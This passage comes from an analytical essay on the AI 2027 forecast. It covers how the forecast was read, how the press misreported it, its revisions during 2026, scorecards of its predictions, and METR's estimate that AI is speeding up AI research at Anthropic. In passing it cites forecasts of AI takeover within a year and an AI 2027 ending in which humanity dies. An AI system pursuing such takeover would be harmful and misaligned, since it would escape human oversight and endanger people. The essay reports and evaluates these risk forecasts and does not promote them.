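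They also suggest agreeing in advance on signs that should make planners reconsider, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. An official who did this could prepare for the scenario in AI 2027 without believing its date. They acknowledge that if the shortest forecasts are right, the preparations may come too late.

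## Whether readers looked at the numbers and reacted when they changed

False rigour could mislead only people who had noticed the supplements, and the audience figures don't show how many had. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that in the first few weeks almost a million people visited the AI 2027 site and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with Dwarkesh Patel. The visitor count includes people who read only the story or left after a paragraph. The best evidence available is only Alexander's impression that a lot of people had missed the supplements.

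The scenario reached a still larger audience as a film, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, made by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Messinger and Floyd (2026) reported in *New Video* that the film had passed 10 million views by March 2026. By the end of 2025, people had spent about 1.4 million hours watching it over 8.9 million views, an average of roughly nine and a half minutes per view, or 29% of the film. 80,000 Hours has no good data on who the viewers were or whether they did anything differently afterwards.

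AI 2027's code had been public for eleven weeks, from 3 April to 19 June 2025, when titotal published the first long check of it.

### The readers who checked

A few people read the supplements promptly and carefully. The blogger Steve Newman read the takeoff forecast and objected to its claim that AI would eventually make AI research about 250 times faster. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. If AI did 99% of the work 250 times faster and left 1% at the human pace, research as a whole would go about 72 times faster. Newman expected at least one bottleneck of this kind.

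The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that by that stage the AI would be better than the best human researchers at everything, so no task would stay at the human pace. He thought Newman should have asked about computing power, which experiments need however clever the researcher is. Greenblatt guessed that a typical employee of an AI company gets a tenth as much out of the same computing power as the best employee does. An AI that surpassed the best employee by an even wider margin might get a hundred times as much out of it as that employee does. The AI Futures Project endorsed his reply. The reply answers Newman's argument as he put it, but it replaces a bottleneck in tasks with one in computing power, and its case then depends mostly on the guess about employees.

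Philip, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, doubted that good benchmark scores would soon mean good work. Lifland pointed him to the timelines supplement. Philip had already seen it and answered that it ignored two of his four concerns and assumed away a third. One of these concerns was that specialist companies hold data that no public benchmark covers and would ration it. He also thought that the forecast's 80% success rate would be "shockingly unreliable" for anything fully autonomous.

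Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, calculated that tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced data centre by 15–17%. The team replied that the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 17% loss amounts to six weeks of growth. Peter Johnson complained on Reddit that the timelines model would predict AGI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus", which is much the same objection as the 15-nanosecond test. The team defended its superexponential curve for current AI but promised to make the curve's influence on the forecast clearer.

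All of these exchanges were about particular numbers and could not have happened without them. But the participants either write about AI or were willing to examine a simulation in detail, so the exchanges show what unusually diligent readers could do with the supplements.

The AI 2027 team planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios. In one early entry, by a writer called Yitzi, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The team replied that shocks like these were one reason its median years were later than its modal year. If each of the three has a 30% chance of happening, each is left out of a story made of likely events, but there is a 66% chance that at least one happens, assuming they are independent.

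The AI 2027 team also asked sceptics for bets, and confirmed two within a few weeks. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. He pays $800 if he is wrong and collects $100 if he is right, so the bet is worth taking for the team if it thinks its chance of winning is better than one in nine. The team member who announced the bet called the odds "criminal" and said the team was basically giving Kulveit money.

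Lifland told Filan that the attention AI 2027 received was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, but that he was disappointed by how little good work built on it. A few people had written alternative scenarios, but these "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped". He wished more people would pick the input they thought the team had estimated worst and explain why. He partly blamed the title for directing attention to the year 2027, though he thought many readers had moved in the right direction by accepting that AGI might come soon.

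### What surveys can tell

Nobody appears to have surveyed people before and after they read AI 2027 or Situational Awareness, or watched one of the videos. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine pieces about the scenario, from mainstream news to videos on the Chinese platform Bilibili, but these don't show what their audiences came to believe.

The closest before-and-after measurement concerns a different work, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Soares, the book's co-author and the president of MIRI, at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, responded to Kestin's questions and counterarguments for 35, and then took questions from the audience. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. Each gave a probability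 that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

The mean estimate, calculated from the midpoints of the answer bands, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median moved more, from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, because the bands are wide. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and this group also became noticeably more confident in its answers. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

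Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk on an audience that had chosen to come, and he had no comparison group. Still, the result makes it plausible that a vivid case for AI risk can change newcomers' views within an hour without a simulation. AI 2027 could have had the same effect on people who never opened a supplement, but nobody has tested this.

Readers reacted much less in an experiment that varied the predicted date. In March 2024, before either forecast came out, Anil Menon and his colleague Zhang randomly assigned Americans to groups, three of which read short texts about when AI would threaten jobs. People who read that the breakthrough was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than people who read that it was distant, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. The researchers called beliefs about the risk "stubborn".

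That experiment was about jobs and used a short text, which is a weaker stimulus than a long and frightening story. But if the finding carries over, most readers of AI 2027 would have worried about as much had it been called AI 2032. So if they hardly reacted when the dates moved, that would not prove they had never believed the forecast.

### Five revisions

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast repeatedly after publication. Those changes offer a rough test of whether public attention followed the evidence.

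| Date | What changed | Reason for the change | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| June and July 2025 | The site showed corrected medians for a superhuman coder (2029 and 2030, from 2027 and 2028). Lifland moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 | Errors in the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down | Blogs and forums |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo gave "around 2030" | His judgment that progress was slower than in the story | Blogs, then newspapers in January |
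| December 2025 | The AI Futures Model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model | Mostly better modelling, with little new evidence | Newspapers and trade press |
| April 2026 | Median for full coding automation: Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 | New measurements, and a lower bar chosen by judgment | No comparable headlines known |
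| August 2026 | Same median: Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 | Two new methods of estimating the date | No comparable headlines known |

The June 2025 corrections should have been the clearest test of whether readers reacted to changes in the numbers, because outsiders had shown that the forecast's arithmetic was partly wrong while AI itself had not changed. Anyone who believed in 2027 because of the model had a reason to believe in it less. The news reached people who read long posts about AI forecasting. The popular audience kept growing, and the 80,000 Hours film came out after titotal's critique.

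Later revisions combined better methods with new evidence, and the largest was the December model. It predicts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers, which is a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder. In its announcement, the AI Futures Project attributed most of the delay in its forecast to a better account of how AI speeds up AI research. It said these improvements had changed its views more than the new evidence had, and that many of the inputs were still "intuitive guesses".

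The new date deserved somewhat more trust than the old one because the team had tested this model more thoroughly, but the change did not show that AI progress had fallen three to five years behind. The size of the change is also unclear. With Lifland's inputs, the announcement gives 2032 for full coding automation in one place and a median of late 2030 in another. The 2032 date probably comes from a single run with every input at its median, and the late 2030 date from the median of all runs.

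Two of the model's authors, Kokotajlo and Lifland, are the clearest cases of people who changed their beliefs because of it. Kokotajlo noticed that it clashed with his feeling that full coding automation could not be more than five years off. He decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. In November, Lifland had moved his median for AGI from 2033 to 2035 because of the model's intermediate results. He was also glad that his April 2025 forecast had been later than the old model's.

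Kokotajlo's and Lifland's biggest changes of mind did not come from these models. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, more than two years before AI 2027 came out. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2038 in January 2024, which he remembers as mainly due to AI improving faster than he expected. By the middle of that year it was 2035, and he recalls that this was because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

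### The headlines of January 2026

Newspapers reported on the December model in the first days of January. The Guardian, in a story that the Irish Examiner also ran, wrote that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It said AI was now likely to code without human help in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and to reach superintelligence in 2034. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delayed "doom timeline" with the same dates. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described the team as "backpedaling" and also gave the new date as 2034. On the same day, TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) said the "doomer scenario" had moved to 2030.

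The worst account appeared in the business magazine Inc., where Sheridan (2026), in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and humanity dies in 2030 in one of the two endings. The April date may have come from the scenario's publication in April 2025. The Daily Mirror ran a headline promising to reveal "exactly how long is left" until the end of humanity, though the new forecast gave no such date.

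The AI Futures Project replied with a list of errors and named the outlets responsible for each. It accused the Guardian, Inc and the Mirror of implying that the team had been confident of 2027. The accusation is fair to Inc but harsh on the Guardian, whose story called 2027 a "most likely" guess.

A more technical and more damaging complaint is that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Mirror compared the old modal year with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. The Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians. Because the team's medians had been later than its mode from the start, such comparisons show a delay even when nobody has changed their mind.

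All four papers also presented Lifland's numbers as Kokotajlo's. The new model's website opened with dates calculated from Lifland's inputs, and the 2034 date for superintelligence apparently came from there. A note at the top left of the page named Lifland. The team has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

Comparing like with like gives a much smaller change.

| What is compared | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
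|---|---|---|---|
| Old modal year with the website's date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | start of 2035 | about 3½ years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | end of 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Kokotajlo's modal year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 or 2 years |

The modal year in the last row comes from Lifland's description to Filan in early 2026. Lifland added that Kokotajlo still saw about a 20% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2027, which readers of the January stories would probably not have guessed.

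One mistake is missing from the team's list. The Independent wrote that Kokotajlo was "explaining the revision" when he posted that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and the Guardian placed the same quotation directly after the new dates. But he had posted it in November, in reply to someone's chart, about a month before the new model came out. His remark was about events in the world, whereas most of the three-to-five-year revision came from changes to the model. Readers therefore got the wrong reason for the revision as well as the wrong size. The Independent's figures are also inconsistent, since it reported both a delay of about three years and a move from late 2027 to 2034.

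The AI 2027 team accepted part of the blame. It called comparing modes with medians a mistake, but said the point was tricky because it had not displayed its new mode or its old medians prominently. Alexander had hinted at the old medians in the subtitle of his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but the note added to the AI 2027 front page in November still gave no figures for those medians. A reporter on deadline had an announcement that described a shift of three to five years, a website with precise dates and a title with a year in it. Finding the proper comparison would have taken some research, and the team published it only after the stories had run.

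The press reported the change in the date, but none of the stories mentioned the bug in the calculation of the research speed-up or Johnson's objections, although the team had published its reply to titotal in December.

### The dates come forward again

Three months later, in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates the other way, bringing them forward by about a year and a half. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" METR had published a new version of its measurements and results for new models. Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every four months, and Lifland every four and a half; both had previously said five and a half. The update also cited the fast-growing revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

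Some of the change in Kokotajlo's forecast came from lowering his requirement for an automated coder. He had required an 80% time horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, and ignoring any further acceleration, the lower requirement makes his forecast about six months earlier, which is a third of his total shift. The faster doubling rate is based on measurements, but the new requirement is as much a judgment as the old one.

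The August revision changed the method more than the date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasting, since nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs and people disagree about the shape of the curve. They added two methods, one based on revenue and the other on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

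Uplift, their favourite, has a simple version that a reader can recalculate by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently makes engineers twice as fast as they would be without it, a gain of 1. He thought an automated coder would correspond to working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. The gain has to double a little over four times to go from 1 to 19, and at his estimate of five months per doubling, it would reach 19 in May 2028.

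The starting figure is uncertain. METR had measured engineers working 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at four times, but they are probably biased upward. If the true figure were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would end in spring 2030, about two years later. The starting measurement hardly mattered in the original model's superexponential runs, by contrast.

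All three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the authors and made them somewhat more confident. The agreement is encouraging, but the same three people chose the inputs for every method, so it isn't independent confirmation. Their final medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, assuming that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible.

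Kokotajlo's forecast for full coding automation was thus back in 2027, this time as his median. The newspapers that reported in January that he had moved his forecast later do not seem to have reported that he moved it back. The April post drew 165 likes and 37 comments on the team's blog, and the August post drew 118 and 27. Likes are a poor measure of readership, but these numbers are small compared with a million visitors. The team still received press coverage in July, between the two revisions, when Axios reported on its proposal to delay superintelligence.

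Several things could explain the difference. A forecaster who predicts catastrophe and then postpones it makes a good story, while one who shifts his estimate by a year and a half in a quarterly update does not. The December model also came with a new website and a larger change. And by late 2026, short timelines were no longer associated mainly with one team. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November for the news site Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. But the August revision used better methods, so on the strength of the evidence it deserved at least as much attention from reporters as the remark Kokotajlo posted in November 2025.

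The popular audience doesn't seem to have reacted to the January headlines either. The 80,000 Hours film gained more than a million views between Christmas 2025 and early March 2026. People can watch a film about a forecast they have stopped believing, so the views show only that the headlines did not end their interest.

The January version of the story also kept appearing after the forecast had changed. On 12 October 2026, after both of the shorter forecasts, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. But his median had been 2028 when AI 2027 came out and the end of 2030 in January. The 2034 date was for superintelligence and was calculated from Lifland's inputs.

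## How the forecasts have fared and what that says about the numbers

Four weeks after that article pushed AGI back to 2034, the AI Futures Project announced that it expected AI to take over AI research in 2027 after all. The announcement doesn't settle whether AI 2027 was right, because its date, its numbers for 2025 and 2026, and its model's reasons for the date could each be right or wrong independently. The numbers for 2025 and 2026 are the easiest to check, since the dates for most of them have passed.

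### AI 2027's numbers so far

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in February 2026. For each of 15 numerical predictions, they compared the actual pace of progress with the predicted one. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they added that newer data pointed to about 75%.

The table shows some of the scenario's predictions. The 2026 results come from the AI Futures Project's August regrading and from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

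| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
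| Gap between the best Chinese and US models, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 7 months |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | yes | no sign of it |

AI 2027 clearly missed on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real bugs in open-source software. In its scenario, scores rise by 13 points by the middle of 2025, but actual scores rose by two and a half. Respondents to a separate survey were also too optimistic. They expected a top score of 88% by the end of that year, and the best was 81%.

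The 65% depends on how one combines the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and a plain average over all 15 gives 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. They had good reason to prefer the lower figure, because most of their uncertainty is about how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce, and a correct forecast of computing power doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

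AI 2027's most important error for its scenario concerned uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI development. Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, and their estimate for the end of the year was only about what they had originally assumed for the beginning. By those estimates, the feedback loop that drives the scenario was most of a year late, even though investment in data centres could be on schedule.

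In August the team put the overall pace at 70–90%. This is not quite comparable with the February figure, because the team had dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. Dropping them is defensible if the aim is to see where things stand now, but it also accounts for part of the improvement.

Predictions made in words are harder to score. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called the ones for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" and about a month late, but granted that they were the easiest to verify. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that their passage about companies training models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. A reader of their grading remarked that nobody can score a claim like "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong.

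The predictions about people and governments did worst. The team's biggest error was in how much the public would care about AI, at least by the survey it had chosen as a measure, and the chapter in which China's government starts taking AGI seriously has not come true. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, where the technical predictions held up but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. The pattern matters for the rest of AI 2027 because its later chapters depend heavily on what a few officials and executives decide.

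AI 2027 still did very well compared with other forecasts. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, even though it predicted faster progress than occurred. Someone who read it in April 2025 and assumed everything would happen a quarter more slowly would have beaten most of the experts.

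### Situational Awareness after two years

Nathan Delisle audited Aschenbrenner's figures in June 2025, and Jamie Harris reviewed the whole essay in March 2026. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) followed around the essay's second anniversary. It marks three predictions as on track, one as wrong and two as open, and leaves two more for later.

Delisle found Aschenbrenner's predicted pace "roughly supported": half an order of magnitude a year from compute and the same from algorithms. Individual models were up to half an order of magnitude above or below that trend. Spending and chip production were on schedule, but the largest training clusters were smaller than Aschenbrenner had expected.

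The three reviews are not fully independent, so where they agree, the agreement comes partly from shared sources. Claude did most of the grading for Harris and also helped to research and draft the scorecard. The scorecard takes its verdict on compute and algorithms from Delisle and much of its case on revenue from Harris.

Some verdicts also went out of date quickly. Harris judged revenue to be Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had expected it to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the most generous count in March was $60 billion. On Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion almost exactly on time. The forecast is still late if it is read as requiring a single company to earn that much, because Anthropic was at about $65 billion in September.

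The only prediction marked "wrong" on the scorecard is that open models, which anyone can download, would fade as the leading companies kept their methods secret. The scorecard's author estimated that the best open models were three to six months behind the frontier. A commenter objected that they were much further behind, and that investors clearly believed in the leaders' advantage. The author conceded that "fading" and "having no lasting advantage" are different claims, and promised to reopen the question if the gap widened to 18 months for two generations of models. The seven-month gap in the table above, which is for Chinese models generally, is well below that threshold. Aschenbrenner can still say that the very best models are secret, but he wanted laboratories locked down to keep such abilities from China, and a lead of some months only delays China in getting them.

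The mid-2026 scorecard lists AGI by 2027 as "open" because nobody had yet shown AI doing research from start to finish. Todd reports that in September OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, and that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important problems. Mathematics is plainly research, though it is an unusually favourable case because a proof needs no laboratory or costly training runs.

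None of this tests the essay's weakest step, the inference from orders of magnitude to an AI researcher, which Delisle deliberately left out of his audit. A forecast can get most of its inputs right and still miss. A commenter on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading quoted Alexander's retrospective on an older forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. The true figure was about 200%, and that error was enough to make her forecast date wrong.

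### The update of November 2026

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, and it guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

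Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. (Roughly, if progress is 90% faster and AI accounts for four-fifths of the increase, AI makes it about 70% faster.) In AI 2027, a speed-up of this size comes five months later. They rushed the update out because they thought it urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

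All of them now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed things down. By this they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would sooner fire all its human researchers than have the world's best ones without AI. In August, Lifland's median for automating coding alone, an easier milestone, had been January 2030. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

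| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Straight-line trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | mid-2028 |
| Trend in how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

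These dates are close together, but several of the methods rely on information from Anthropic, so an error in its figures would affect more than one of them.

### Why this does not vindicate the model

The AI Futures Model had not predicted the acceleration. In forecasts the team had published from it less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026.

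If METR is right about the speed-up, it counts against the model. Suppose somebody had been 90% sure in August that the model was sound, and thought such a speed-up had a 30% chance if the model wasn't sound. After learning that the speed-up had happened, they should be only about 55% sure. This is true even though the forecast moved back towards the year in the title. Underestimating progress is as much an error as overestimating it, and Lifland and colleagues treated it as one. They listed possible explanations for the error but could not settle on one.

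The February 2027 date in the table has the same problem. To get it, the team threw away every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate and took the median of the rest. With Kokotajlo's inputs, that leaves fewer than one run in 25. This method is correct if the model is basically right and the world happened to follow one of its unlikely paths. But if the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, the surviving runs may match METR's estimate by accident, and there is little reason to trust the rest of their results. The date is also sensitive to which estimates the runs have to match. It moved later when the team added a second one, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

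The story in AI 2027 deserves more credit than the model, because it had a speed-up of about this size arriving in the spring of 2027. Its authors moved away from that pace during 2025 and only partly returned to it in their updates of April and August 2026. The spring 2027 date came from Kokotajlo's informal judgment, so he deserves most of the credit.

### Whether Anthropic really sped up that much

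METR's estimate is far from certain. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that a majority of the evidence it found most informative had been redacted. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Outsiders can check little of it, which is an odd position for a forecasting team whose best defence had always been that its work was public.

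The main measurement compares scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index before and after October 2025. It finds that scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work, though he still considers the central finding significant.

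In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) finds Google DeepMind's results on research automation closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic.

AI 2027 follows the leading company, so a slower DeepMind does not contradict it. Tadepalli argues that it is harder to explain how DeepMind then caught up. Six months earlier, its public models had been far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but its new ones did extremely well on benchmarks, which would be surprising if AI help had become decisive and its rivals had much more of it. He allows that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

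Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings in an explainer before he changed his mind. He noticed that METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training but not for experiments. By one model, doubling the growth of experimental computing power would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. He thought Anthropic had probably increased it, because researchers who get more done with AI have more experiments worth running.

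Tadepalli also went back to the staff polls. Anthropic's researchers had reported, by emoji reactions on Slack, that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI, and he doubted anyone there would agree to that. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. From such answers, Tadepalli calculated a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 10–12% faster.

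That figure is probably too low, as he expects, partly because GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant and the comparison leaves out whatever it contributed. But asking people what they would give up is better than asking them for a multiple, because people easily remember the week when AI saved four days and forget the weeks when it didn't. Until somebody outside Anthropic can examine the missing evidence, 1.7 is a reasonable estimate with a good chance of being far from the true value.

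### How people received it

Many specialists changed their own forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had said only that it might cross it imminently. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI taking over within a year.

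Mowshowitz had written in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's finding meant events were several months ahead of AI 2027. He still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He also thought people should have believed Anthropic and OpenAI, which had been describing this pace for months, without needing three visitors from METR to confirm it.

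The most useful response, Davidson's (2026) *Updates from METR report*, separated the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then run away, which the news tended to merge. Davidson moved strongly towards the first claim but only moderately towards the second. A near doubling of the pace without a shortage of computing power for experiments rules out the view that such shortages would slow progress immediately. They could still slow it later, or better algorithms might work only in ever larger models. Tadepalli similarly points out that many people with long timelines accept that AI could automate AI research but doubt that it would then quickly master everything else, because it would lack data from other fields. METR's study has no evidence on that.

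Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model of Davidson's that gives superintelligence in about a year. But that estimate assumes that software improvements alone can set off runaway progress, which Davidson was less sure about.

The update made less of an impression outside this circle. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, responded the day after it appeared. He recalled that the audience at a book talk had laughed when he asked why critics of data centres and people worried about extinction had so little to do with each other. He noted that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, commenting on the update, had given about a 20% chance that AI would disrupt normal life within a year, possibly by killing people. Wennerberg complained that such warnings were buried under "dry qualifiers". He quoted AI 2027's passage about biological weapons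 and declined to judge whether the predictions were true.

### If AI arrives on time

It is too early to say whether the date was right. Even after 2027 ends, the outcome will be weak evidence about the model.

With Lifland's inputs, the time-horizon method gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 before the corrections and about 30% after them. If the coder arrives by then, the outcome favours the uncorrected version by 55 to 30, or less than two to one. If it doesn't, the outcome favours the corrected version by 70 to 45, which is closer still. Even if the coder does arrive by then, nobody would have a reason to restore the bug, because the code did not do what its authors intended.

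Lifland's opinion of his own adjustments shows how quickly such verdicts can change. In August he was glad he had set his median for a superhuman coder at 2030, which he thought looked more right than the December 2028 he cited as the old model's output. By November he expected AI to replace both coders and researchers in 2027, so even the old model's date now looked too late, though the model's quality had not changed.

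A fairer test of a model is whether it correctly predicts the quantities that are supposed to cause the result, before anyone has measured them. In AI 2027, the most important of these is how much AI speeds up AI research. The original timelines model failed when titotal ran this part of it backwards over past years, and its replacement gave very low odds to the speed-up METR then estimated. The new forecasts will soon face a similar test. The filtered model has a median of February 2027, while the trend in the speed-up reported by staff points to mid-2028. Measurements of that speed-up next spring should help show which is closer, well before anyone can agree on whether a superhuman researcher has arrived.
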